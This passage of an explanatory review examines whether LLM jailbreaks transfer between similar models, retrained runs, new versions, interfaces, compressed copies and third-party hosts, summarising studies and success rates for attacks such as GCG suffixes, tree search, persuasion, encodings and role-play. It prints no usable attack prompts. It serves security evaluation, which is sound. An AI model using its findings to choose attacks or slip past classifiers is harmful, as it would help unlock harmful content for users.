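Similar models often also share training data and safety methods, and either could explain why they share jailbreaks. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more similar by distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the answers of another (the teacher). They trained the student on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals to preserve its safeguards. They never asked the teacher anything harmful. They did this with three pairs of models from different families, and the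 largest increase in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42.

After distillation, jailbreaks that were strong on the student succeeded more often on the teacher. The first test used the fixed set of prompts and an unchanged teacher, so the prompts themselves can't have become more effective. Distillation changed which prompts were strong on the student, and these were now more often the ones that worked on the teacher. In a second test, GCG was run on each student before and after distillation, and the suffixes built afterwards worked better on the teacher. The second test is stronger evidence because distillation improved the attacks as well as the choice among them. Overfitting to a source model is therefore less of a handicap if the source closely imitates the target.

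It is less clear that the rise in similarity caused the improvement. Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, but transfer didn't follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest that one layer's representations can't capture the behaviour of a whole model. Distillation may also have changed the student in ways that the similarity measure misses.

### Thirty attacks on ten models

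Only the companies can calculate this similarity for closed models, because it requires the models' internal representations, but outsiders can run the same attacks on many models. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang and colleagues ran their 30 rebuilt attacks on ten models, six of them closed. Twenty attacks succeeded at least half the time on six or more models, and 15 did so on seven or more. Thirteen succeeded at least 70 per cent of the time on six or more models. The strongest succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on as many as eight.

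These counts are better evidence about attack techniques than about fixed prompts, because Fang and colleagues ran every attack afresh on every model, and six of the 30 are adaptive, revising their prompts in response to the target's answers. Replaying one stored prompt could succeed much less often. The choice of models also favours the attacks. Most of the original papers targeted GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and both are among the ten models tested. The ten also include GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model on which even the weakest attack succeeded half the time.

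On GPT-5.1 the attacks had an average success rate of 29.5 per cent, and six of them never worked. One attack succeeded 94 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1, 100 per cent on Qwen3-14B and 0 per cent on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The average on GPT-OSS-120B was only 9.1 per cent, and half the attacks never worked on it, but Mousetrap, which has the model decode a disguised request step by step, succeeded 82 per cent of the time.

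The ranking of whole families of attacks also changes between models. On GPT-4, adaptive attacks had an average success rate of 71.5 per cent, compared with 45.0 per cent for attacks that try many independent versions. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with 26.8 per cent for adaptive attacks and 50.9 per cent for those that try many versions. Disguising a request as code or another formal structure worked 65.2 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 and 2.1 per cent on GPT-OSS-120B. Fang and colleagues suggest that commercial assistants have to handle code and structured queries reliably, which may leave more room for such disguises. They class only three attacks as formal, however, so the difference may be specific to those three.

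### Identical training, different jailbreaks

GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) varies one thing at a time.

A language model learns to predict text from a huge collection during pretraining, then learns to follow instructions and refuse some requests during post-training. Both stages involve chance. In this experiment, one random seed set a model's starting weights and the order of its pretraining text, and another set the order of its post-training examples.

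Chang and colleagues began with 75 pretrained models of one billion parameters each, using three pretraining seeds for each of 25 data recipes (ways of choosing and filtering the training text). They applied the same safety post-training to each pretrained model with two different seeds, which made 150 models. They collected 20 answers from each of these models to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded the share that a judge didn't label as refusals.

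Every model therefore had 3,212 rates, and the correlation between two models' rates shows whether they break on the same prompts. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, and that noise lowers the correlation. Chang and colleagues correct for it with

corrected r = r / √(ρₐ · ρᵦ),

where ρₐ and ρᵦ are the correlations that each model would have with itself if it answered all the prompts again. In one typical pair, the correction raised r from 0.933 to 0.985.

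| What the two models share | Average correlation | Prompts working at least 90% of the time on one model that also do on the other | Template leads of 10 to 20 points that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. For all 25 recipes, the correlation was highest within a run, lower between runs on the same data, and lowest between runs on different data. The prompts that break a model are so specific to its run that results on 50 random prompts identified the right run among the 75 in 98 per cent of trials. A similar test using all the prompts identified the data recipe of an unfamiliar run only 48 per cent of the time.

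The data have more effect on how often jailbreaks succeed against a model than on which prompts succeed. They accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in the models' average jailbreak success rates, compared with 32 per cent for the pretraining run and 19 per cent for the post-training seed. This order is uncertain because the run's share was larger than the data's when a second judge scored the responses.

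Chang and colleagues next tested whether the seed explains the difference between runs by pretraining one model twice more from its original seed. Calculations on graphics processors aren't exactly repeatable, and in a separate check the weights of runs with the same seed already differed after the first step. By the end of training, the first rerun's weights were 94 per cent as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed. After post-training, models from different runs with this one seed had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for copies of a single run. Even a developer who retrained a model with the same seed, code and data would therefore get one with noticeably different weaknesses. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, made no detectable difference.

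The results might also have depended on the safety data, so Chang and colleagues took three pretrained models and replaced all 110,800 safety examples in the first stage of post-training with examples from other public collections. The gap between copies of one run and models from different runs was 0.178, almost the same as the 0.175 with the original data. Because every model in that comparison had the new safety data, it doesn't show whether a model breaks on the same prompts before and after such a change.

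Agreement also depends on where the prompts come from. With the original safety data, models from different runs of one recipe correlated at 0.890 on plain harmful requests, 0.847 on prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, and 0.772 on HarmBench's jailbreaks, which put harmful requests into human-written templates. Two models may therefore refuse much the same direct requests but differ more when the requests are disguised.

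About half of the difference between runs seems to come from how strongly each prompt triggers refusal. Earlier research found that a single direction in a model's internal representations controls much of its tendency to refuse. For each prompt, Chang and colleagues set one model's value along this direction to match that of a model from another run. Across 12 such transfers, the edit closed 49 per cent of the gap between how much two runs usually agree and how much two copies of one run agree. The edited model's average rate of non-refusal barely changed. When they assigned the values to the wrong prompts, agreement fell. They tested only one data recipe and one layer, but the result suggests how two models can refuse equally often and still break on different prompts.

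The near-perfect agreement between copies of one run is weaker evidence about ordinary updates, because the copies differed only in the order of their post-training examples. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied models that developers had fine-tuned, meaning trained further, from a shared pretrained model. A predictor based on the pretrained model's representations identified with substantial accuracy which jailbreaks would transfer to a fine-tuned version left out of the predictor's training data. If Quill 4 were Quill 3 with further training, Ana's request would be more likely to keep working than if the company had pretrained Quill 4 from scratch.

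### Why the top attack changes

Chang and colleagues checked whether the best of HarmBench's 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on another. The best template was the same in 67 per cent of model pairs that differed in post-training seed, but in only 27 per cent of pairs that differed in pretraining seed. That seems hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.811.

The two figures are compatible because a correlation reflects large differences across all the prompts, while small differences can decide which one ranks first. Suppose five templates work 92, 90, 88, 40 and 10 per cent of the time on one model, and 87, 91, 90, 45 and 8 per cent of the time on another. The correlation is 0.99, but the first template drops to third place even though it still works 87 per cent of the time.

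A tester can expect a strong attack to remain fairly strong on a model from another run of the same recipe, but has little reason to expect it to remain the strongest. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93 per cent as often on a model from another run. Success rates fell from at least 90 per cent to at most 10 in only about two of every thousand comparisons. When one template led another by more than 20 points, the order reversed 8.9 per cent of the time, about a third as often as for leads of 10 to 20 points. Each template's score is based on only 5 to 24 prompts, which helps explain why the best template differed a third of the time even between copies of one run.

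The high correlation also hides many differences in how models respond to particular prompts. Some templates are strong on almost every model, and some requests are easy to unlock almost everywhere. When Chang and colleagues removed these general effects from the HarmBench results, the correlation between different runs of one recipe fell to 0.421, while copies of one run still correlated at 0.946. This qualifies Angell and colleagues' conclusion that jailbreaks aren't "idiosyncratic quirks of individual safety-tuned models". Much of a jailbreak's success seems to come from weaknesses that models share, but how well a particular template works with a particular request depends heavily on the pretraining run.

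These results all come from small models, and they count any coherent answer as a success unless the judge labels it a refusal. The judge missed many refusals, so its average success rate of 52.8 per cent fell to 27.8 per cent after an audit. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models themselves, copies of one run still agreed more than different runs did. The gap in agreement was 0.156 by their labels and 0.203 by the judge's, before any correction for noise.

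The results also do not show how the gap between copies of one run and different runs changes as models grow. Measured by refusals, the gap was 0.204 at 150 million parameters and 0.171 at one billion. Measured by harmful answers, it rose from 0.064 to 0.165. Testing larger models would require several complete pretraining runs of each. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which a single run of a seven-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours of processor time.

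## From one version of a model to the next

Suppose the company behind Quill 3 releases Quill 4 and the library switches to it. If Ana's stored request then fails, the new model may be harder to jailbreak in general, or only her exact wording may have stopped working. A new version number can cover several kinds of change, and companies make some changes without updating the number.

### Changes with and without a new name

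The most fundamental change is a new pretraining run. Chang and colleagues found that this shifts a model's weak points even when the data stay the same. A company can also keep the pretrained model and redo only the post-training, for example by adding refusals of known attacks. It can also replace the safety classifiers without changing the weights, or change the default system prompt or sampling settings.

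An outsider who sees only the replies often can't tell which of these changes stopped an attack, but the cause affects where else the attack might work. If a new classifier blocks Ana's request, the request may still succeed wherever the same weights run without that classifier. A refusal that Quill 4 learned in post-training carries over to every deployment of its weights.

Such changes are harder to notice when the model's name stays the same. *JailbreakRadar* (2024), a comparison of jailbreak attacks, repeated its tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks because developers often improve safety training "without release notes". GPT-4's results were steadier, and *JailbreakRadar* suggests that minor updates may explain their small fluctuations. But random sampling also produces small fluctuations, so a tester who wants to detect a silent update should first repeat the attack several times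 on one day to learn how much the success rate varies when nothing has changed. Only a larger shift would suggest an update, and it wouldn't show whether the weights, a classifier or a setting had changed.

### Stored attacks and fresh ones

The gibberish suffixes that GCG produces are an early example of stored attacks becoming less effective. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark, published suffixes together with their success rates. When it tested them again on 5 June 2024, the rate on GPT models had fallen to about 5 per cent, "likely due to safety patches". *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists the benchmark's published rates as 47 per cent on GPT-3.5 and 4 per cent on GPT-4. If those were the starting rates, nearly all of the fall happened on GPT-3.5, because the suffixes had hardly worked on GPT-4.

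GPT-3.5 was still vulnerable to new suffixes. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (October 2024) trained a model to write them and tried 200 on each request. At least one succeeded for 96 per cent of requests on GPT-3.5's January 2024 snapshot, and for 12 per cent on an older GPT-4 snapshot. The number of tries may account for much of the difference from the stored suffixes, and the new suffixes may have been no stronger individually. If each had only a 1.6 per cent chance of working, at least one of 200 independent tries would still succeed for 96 per cent of requests.

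*All in How You Ask for It* (2024) tested handwritten jailbreaks and an automated method on three snapshots of GPT-3.5, from March, June and November 2023. The handwritten jailbreaks worked less well as the model was updated. The automated method, which used the target model to create new prompts each time, kept a success rate above 80 per cent on all three snapshots. Someone who had tested only the handwritten jailbreaks would have concluded that GPT-3.5 was becoming much more secure, even though the automated results showed no clear progress.

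Replaying Ana's text on Quill 4 tests only the prompt claim. Because the text stays the same, any change in its success rate beyond chance must come from the target system or the judge. That makes replay a good regression test, which checks whether an old fault has returned. Alotaibi and Ahmed propose replaying stored attacks for this purpose whenever a developer updates a model.

An adaptive attack tests how easily an attacker can get past the current safeguards. The attacker can find a new route if the old one is blocked, so this is the better test of the technique claim. But the result also depends on the attacker's skill and budget, which can change between tests.

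Replaying stored jailbreak prompts tends to overstate a new model's improvement, because people store prompts that worked on older models, and few of these target weaknesses that only the new model has. Among Chang and colleagues' models, only about 61 per cent of the prompts that nearly always worked on one model also nearly always worked on another from the same data recipe, although nobody had improved either model's safeguards. Many stored prompts can therefore stop working when the weights change, even if the new model is no more robust.

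### Three Claude models

A newer version can also be easier to jailbreak. *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation* (2024) found this with two snapshots of GPT-4 Turbo. Its attack makes the model rate and then improve a text the attacker supplies. In its full form, the attack succeeded 86 per cent of the time on the January 2024 snapshot and 92 per cent on the April one. With three weaker kinds of starting text, success rates rose from 4–14 per cent on the January snapshot to 32–80 per cent on the April one.

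*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports a similar reversal on a much larger scale. Franco tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from privacy to cybersecurity. An open model without the refusals that safety training produces wrote the attacks, so no attack failed because the attacking model refused to write it.

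The study used four families of attack. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) writes several versions of a request, reads the target's answers, drops the weak versions and refines the rest, for up to three steps. PAIR also revises its prompts but doesn't build a tree. Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP) uses persuasion, such as an appeal to authority, and never uses the target's answer. The fourth family is a set of six static disguises, including encodings and role-play templates.

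A scoring model flagged apparent successes during each attack. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed them, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four judges rated the answer harmful. This second stage could remove false successes but couldn't recover real ones that the scoring model had missed.

Only TAP and PAP ran against all three models, with one attempt per request for each attack. That gives 15,652 attempts per model.

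| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion (PAP) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The newest model had the highest combined rate. Persuasion hardly ever worked on Fable 5, but on Fable 5.1 it was almost as effective as tree search.

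The models also failed on different subjects. Opus 4.8 failed most often on phishing and ransomware (26.7 per cent) and exploit development (21.9 per cent), while both Fable models were at or near zero on both. Fable 5.1 failed most often on psychological manipulation (45.6 per cent) and white-collar crime (31.7 per cent). Fable 5 failed least often overall but had the highest rate of the three on misinformation (21.7 per cent).

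Franco attributes most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search to Fable 5 replying less often. Across both attacks, Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0 per cent of attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76.4 per cent and Fable 5 in 56.1 per cent. When he excluded empty replies, the tree-search rates of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were nearly equal, but the large differences under persuasion remained.

That adjustment is useful for studying how a model behaves once it answers, but it can mislead someone assessing the whole system. An attack that gets an empty reply has failed, possibly because a classifier blocked the request. The adjustment also uses a different set of attempts for each model. If Fable 5 returned empty replies to the requests that most often jailbroke Opus 4.8, similar rates on the remaining attempts wouldn't show that the same requests jailbreak both models equally often.

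Whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 has the higher rate depends on how many of the five judges must agree. If one vote is enough, Opus 4.8 has the higher rate, at 10.39 per cent against 9.91 per cent for Fable 5.1. If all five must agree, Fable 5.1's rate is clearly higher, at 4.11 per cent against 1.37 per cent for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 has the lowest rate at every threshold. The one-vote figures mainly reflect what the first scoring model flagged, because at least one judge confirmed nearly everything that model had flagged.

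Franco also read a small random sample of unanimous verdicts on persuasion attacks against Fable 5.1. About a fifth of the confirmed answers opened with a refusal or an educational framing but then supplied the harmful content, so he agreed with the judges. Nobody has checked the verdicts on a large scale. Franco gives no success rate for the plain requests, so some of Fable 5.1's higher rate may come from requests it would have answered without any persuasion.

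### Did the model change or the attacker?

Franco concludes that "robustness does not monotonically improve from one version to the next", and that operators should test every version separately. However, he tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and with a different attacker, which complicates the comparison. Qwen3-32B generated the attacks on the first two models and Qwen3.8-27B generated those on Fable 5.1, both with their refusals removed. Franco switched because Qwen3-32B was no longer the strongest attacker available. In tree search, he also changed the scoring model from Qwen3.7 Max to the attacker itself.

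He argues that the change of attacker can't account for the whole increase, partly because the two attacker models are similar in size and ancestry. But they belong to different generations, and he replaced the first because stronger models had appeared. Their similar size is therefore weak evidence that they write equally persuasive prompts.

Franco also expects a better attacker to raise success rates about equally across attack families. He says that persuasion became much more effective while the difference in tree search, among answered attempts, was "exactly zero", but his table shows the tree-search rate rising from 9.74 to 12.07 per cent. The expectation is also doubtful, because tree search, unlike one-shot persuasion, can recover from a clumsy first prompt by trying others. A better attacker might therefore help persuasion much more than tree search, which is the pattern he found.

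His best argument concerns child safety, where the success rate of tree search fell from 10.17 per cent on Fable 5 to 5.49 per cent on Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker shouldn't make a model look safer. But the change of scoring model affected this comparison and may have altered which successes reached the judges. Confirmed child-safety jailbreaks by persuasion also rose from one to 34, and the total across both attacks hardly changed, from 77 on Fable 5 to 75 on Fable 5.1.

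The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 avoids these problems because it used the same attacker and scoring model for both. The combined success rate on cybersecurity requests fell from 9.24 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 0.28 per cent for Fable 5, but Fable 5 did worse on misinformation. This is good evidence that an overall improvement can hide a weakness in one category, although the two models belong to different product lines.

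The evidence that Fable 5.1 is less robust than Fable 5 is weaker. Successful persuasion attacks rose from 33 to 597, but both the target model and the attacker had changed. That is a large increase to attribute to the new attacker alone, since it is similar in size to the old one. Still, without a direct test of the attackers, nobody can say how much of the increase each change caused. Franco acknowledges that running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, and that he hasn't done it.

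For persuasion, a simpler test would probably be enough. These prompts don't depend on the target's answers, so a tester could replay the 7,826 prompts written for Fable 5.1 on Fable 5 and use the same judges. If about 8 per cent succeeded, the newer attacker would account for the increase. If almost none did, that would mean Fable 5.1 is less resistant to persuasion than Fable 5.

Franco's practical advice holds in either case. If Fable 5.1 is weaker, operators who upgrade need a new test. If the newer attacker explains the increase, the 2.72 per cent measured on Fable 5 is out of date, and operators who keep the old model also need a new test.

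### The same attacks on old and new versions

Running the same set of attacks on both versions rules out differences caused by a changing attacker. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, did this with Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. It assembled the jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, such as personas, false claims of authority and text encodings (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). A program combined the blocks at random to make 1,000 jailbreaks, and experts chose the combinations for another 500.

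A jailbreak counts as universal here if it succeeds on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats). Ten of the expert-made jailbreaks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had a similar or greater number of universal jailbreaks. The random combinations also produced more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5.

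The pattern would fit a new safeguard aimed at biology, though the test can't identify the cause. The count also doesn't show how large the improvement was. It would fall by ten whether ten jailbreaks stopped working entirely or only dropped from an 80 to a 70 per cent success rate.

The same test can't reveal any change in the strongest models. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and none on the newer Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The old and new models may still differ in robustness in ways this set of attacks can't detect. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that finding no universal jailbreak in the test does not certify a model as secure.

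Franco's 1,315 confirmed jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 620 of Fable 5 are consistent with these zeros because he counted successes on single requests, while a universal jailbreak has to work across most of a domain. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, such as tree search, because these are often more complex and expensive.

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 attack methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, especially within the same family. Their judge counts an answer as a success only if it shows an understanding of the harmful request and fulfils it completely, so polite but useless replies don't inflate the rate. A small model they trained to apply this standard matched human labels on 95.15 per cent of 330 answers.

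The trend may overstate the improvement in security. Huang and colleagues prepared 660 attack prompts from 60 harmful questions. If every model received the same prompts, newer models may have resisted them because their developers already knew the methods. All 330 labelled answers came from GPT-4o-mini, so the judge's accuracy on the other 11 models is less certain. Attacks also sometimes succeeded less often on small models because those models couldn't follow complicated attack instructions.

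Alotaibi and Ahmed report seemingly contrary evidence from REPRO, their program that repeatedly revises attack prompts in response to a target model's answers. They noticed that attacks found on earlier models such as Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 "with minimal adaptation", but they didn't systematically measure how often.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's figures on speed are only indirect evidence that reusing old attacks helps. In a sample of 211 requests across five models, the median attack needed 24 queries, which is normally the size of the program's first batch of prompts. Up to eight prompts in that batch could come from attacks that had worked before. But Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't repeat the experiment without the stored attacks, which may have contributed little. The verdicts on Grok are also less certain than those on other models. When three judges reviewed 33 replies from a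 fast version of Grok 4.1, all three agreed on only 61 per cent of them.

The remark is still compatible with Huang and colleagues' lower rates, because an attack that fails as a fixed prompt can still work as a technique with a little adaptation. Timm and colleagues built their test on the same assumption. They expected companies to block widely shared prompts, so they usually wrote a new version of the underlying method.

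### A shrinking collection of working jailbreaks

0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells a scanner to detect them, replays its collection on each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 stored jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. These are the company's own counts, and the Fable 5 count is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to the model before 0DIN finished the test.

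Hall interprets the series as a steady improvement in security. Fewer of the stored attacks did work on each new model, at least under 0DIN's procedure. But Hall doesn't give the size of the collection, the number of tries per jailbreak or the standard for success, and a change in any of these could alter the count without any change in the model.

The fall from 130 to 91 is small enough that the bias in stored attacks might explain it. If the 91 were all among the 130, then 70 per cent of the working jailbreaks kept working. Chang and colleagues found similar losses between models that nobody had tried to make more secure, although they used a stricter standard for a working prompt. The fall from 91 to 11 is much larger, and Franco's results also suggest that Fable 5 resists many attacks better than Opus 4.8 does, by a margin that varies with the attack.

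| Attack | Successes on Opus 4.8 | Successes on Fable 5 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored jailbreaks (Hall) | 91 | 11, test unfinished | 88% |
| Static disguises (Franco) | 80 | 17 | 79% |
| One-shot persuasion (Franco) | 235 | 33 | 86% |
| Tree search (Franco) | 667 | 393 | 41% |

Successes fell by about four-fifths or more for the first three attacks, which don't respond to the target's answers, but by less than half for tree search, which does. The static disguises had hardly worked on Opus 4.8 either, succeeding in 80 of nearly 47,000 attempts. A company that relied only on the stored jailbreaks would therefore overestimate how much harder Fable 5 is to jailbreak for someone who keeps trying.

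A falling replay count can't show that no jailbreak works, even if it reaches zero. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, searches for new attacks as well as using known ones. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies says his team had found universal jailbreaks, which give consistent help with a harmful process over many exchanges, for every model it had tried. His examples include work on GPT-5, so the record supports the claim that working jailbreaks exist for models up to that time and makes it likely that they exist for later ones.

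Jailbreaking a newer model sometimes took much more effort. Davies compares two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about 10 minutes with a known public attack, but needed more than seven hours to break the second. He attributes the difference more to dedicated work on safeguards, such as separate classifiers and additional training, than to general improvements in the models' abilities. On one model, biological misuse requests took about five hours to unlock and other harmful requests about 10 minutes, so even a large improvement may cover only part of what a new version should refuse.

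Davies calls attack time a rough measure. It depends on the attackers as well as the model, and his team developed more sophisticated methods whenever defenders made progress. A model that took seven hours to break at release may therefore be breakable in much less time a year later, even if its weights and safeguards haven't changed.

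## From one interface to another

Suppose Ana gets an ending from Quill 3 on the library's website, then sends the same text through the company's app an hour later and gets nothing. The weights may be identical, but each interface has its own system prompt, settings, memory and classifiers, any of which can determine whether a jailbreak works.

### Where an attempt fails

A jailbreak of a system with classifiers has to get past an input check, the model's own training and an output check. Its chance of success is therefore

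P(success) = P(request passes) × P(model complies, given that) × P(answer passes, given both).

If these are 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9 on the library's page, the request succeeds about 68 per cent of the time. If the app differs only in its input classifier, which lets through 1 per cent of attempts, the success rate there falls to 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.7 per cent, although the model still complies with 80 per cent of the requests that reach it.

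There would then be about an 87 per cent chance that all twenty replays in the app fail, and most likely none of them would reach the model. The classifier is hiding a defect in the model, so the failures don't show that the model refuses.

Masking also hides improvements. If the company retrained Quill 3 to comply 10 per cent of the time instead of 80, the success rate would fall from 68 to 9 per cent on the library's page and from 0.7 to 0.09 per cent in the app. Detecting the change in the app would take thousands of attempts.

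The middle factor can also differ between interfaces that share the same weights, because it covers only the requests that got through. A strict classifier may pass only the vaguest versions of a request, and the model may respond to those differently than to more specific ones. A tester who measures 0.8 on one interface therefore can't reuse that figure for another.

A tester can't tell from the reply alone which layer stopped an attempt. Anthropic's API labels both classifier blocks and the model's own refusals "refusal", and adds a category that shows which classifier acted. But Anthropic leaves the category blank when a refusal fits none of its named policy areas, so a blank category doesn't show which layer stopped the attempt.

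### System prompts and chat templates

The system prompt mostly affects the middle factor. *RAID* (2025), which proposes a new attack, also tested an older one, COLD-Attack, on Llama-2-7B. COLD-Attack succeeded 50 per cent of the time with a basic system prompt and 20 per cent with a more complex one. This is one attack on an old, small model, but the drop is large enough that we can learn little about the weights from a success rate reported without the system prompt.

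Default prompts differ between models, so testing each model with its own default doesn't remove the problem. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) prints two of these prompts. Vicuna's only describes a helpful and polite assistant, while Llama 2's also forbids harmful, unethical or illegal content.

Interfaces also differ in who can write these instructions. A programmer using an API can often add a developer message, which ranks above the user's words, but someone typing into an app usually can't. *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts* (2025) compared an attack with and without a purpose-written developer message, and the version with the message did better on every target. A tester who pastes only the user's part of such an attack into an app is testing a different attack, so its failure doesn't show that the original fails.

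An app's hidden system prompt might also make a model more compliant. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), a psychology study of GPT-4o, reports that refusals were "practically constant" in a pilot run through the API, though they had been extremely rare on the ChatGPT website. The researchers suspected that the website's system prompt explained the difference, and they moved the study to the website. However, they couldn't explain why the refusals were concentrated in the control conditions, and their requests weren't jailbreaks.

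A better test holds the model and the attacks constant and changes only the system prompt. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses this design, running 2,622 attack prompts on one small Gemma model under each of 100 system prompts.

The chat template sits below the system prompt. *ChatBug* (2024) defines it as a format for representing conversations as sequences of tokens. It marks where the user's words end and the model's begin. A company that serves its own closed model normally applies the template itself, but anyone who hosts an open model has to choose the right one.

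*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) simulated an engineer switching to a new model but keeping the old template. Most of the seven-billion-parameter models it tested, though not Mistral, then gave more harmful answers even without an attack. With an attack that appends one character to the input, every model instead gave the most harmful answers under its correct template. A host that uses the wrong template can therefore make plain requests succeed and make a jailbreak less effective.

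### Sampling, length limits and memory

Default sampling settings also differ between interfaces. The API for GPT-5.3 Instant, a model that also runs in ChatGPT, uses a default temperature of 1.0, while Ollama, a program for running open models, uses 0.8. Chouldechova and colleagues found that temperature can matter much more over many attempts than in a single one. Two interfaces may therefore look equally safe when a test tries each request once, but differ when an attacker keeps trying.

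A limit on answer length can hide a jailbreak's success. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cut replies off at 128 tokens. In one test of a small Qwen model, a language-model judge rated 21.1 per cent of replies harmful, while human labelling gave 38.3 per cent. Many replies opened like refusals, began to comply and then hit the limit. The same jailbreak might count as a failure in an app with short answers and as a success through an API that lets the model finish.

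Stored memory can trigger a classifier, but it could also help an attacker. If the app has stored the fact that Ana directs plays, her cast-list request may seem more plausible to the model.

There is hardly any direct evidence on this. Two recent comparisons of ChatGPT with OpenAI's API deliberately kept memory out, one with logged-out sessions and the other with temporary chats. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found differences between API and logged-in use, but that study covered only 13 prompts, drawn from ordinary benchmarks and shopping advice.

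### Compressed weights

Many people run a model as a 4-bit copy, which takes up about a quarter of the space because each weight is rounded to one of sixteen values. This rounding is called quantisation. Kaya compared three models of three to four billion parameters with their 4-bit copies and registered the main tests in advance.

Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 per cent of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8 per cent when quantised to 4 bits. Fifty-four prompts worked only on the full-precision version and 13 only on the 4-bit version. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks, so it wasn't better at recognising harm.

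Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change on those prompts. But when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the 4-bit copy continued into harmful content 24.2 per cent of the time, against 18.0 per cent for the original. The third model, Qwen3-4B, didn't change significantly in either test.

A single prompt that stops working on a compressed copy is weak evidence of any of this. The 8-bit copies are compressed much less, and their overall rates hardly changed, yet in the test with forced openings the verdict still changed on between 3 and 10 per cent of prompts. Some replies are so close to the line between complying and refusing that a tiny change in the weights can change the outcome in either direction.

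To test whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors or replaced them with random ones, and the average effect was close to zero. Applying half the real error lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points, and reversing the error's sign reversed the effect. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding, so "4-bit" is an incomplete description of a build. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, did not change compliance in either Llama or Qwen2.5.

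Other results are similarly mixed. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that a 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied with 44.13 per cent of 426 harmful requests, while the original complied with 35.92 per cent. A suffix built to exploit the difference widened the gap from about 8 points to about 14, mainly because the original refused more. Kaya cites an audit in which compression changed refusal rates by up to 57 points in some builds, but by no more than 3 in any Q4_K_M build. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier work and calls the findings on compression after training inconclusive. A tester who finds a jailbreak on either the compressed copy or the original has to rerun it on the other before reporting that it works there too.

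### Hosts that serve something else

Hosts don't always disclose that they have compressed or altered a model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check from the answers alone. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the host and from a reference copy of the weights, then calculates

D = S(reference, reference) + S(host, host) − 2 · S(reference, host),

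where S is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt, based on how many positions hold the same character or token. If both sources produce answers with the same probabilities, D should be close to zero. A large D means that answers from different sources resemble each other less than answers from the same source do.

In the summer of 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a Llama model hosted by one of nine companies. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. One host's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Some of the other 20 may also have been altered, since in simulations with ten answers per prompt the test typically detected an altered model only 77 per cent of the time. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, a host that passed every test, though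 according to the paper he did the work at Stanford and didn't share the results with any host beforehand.

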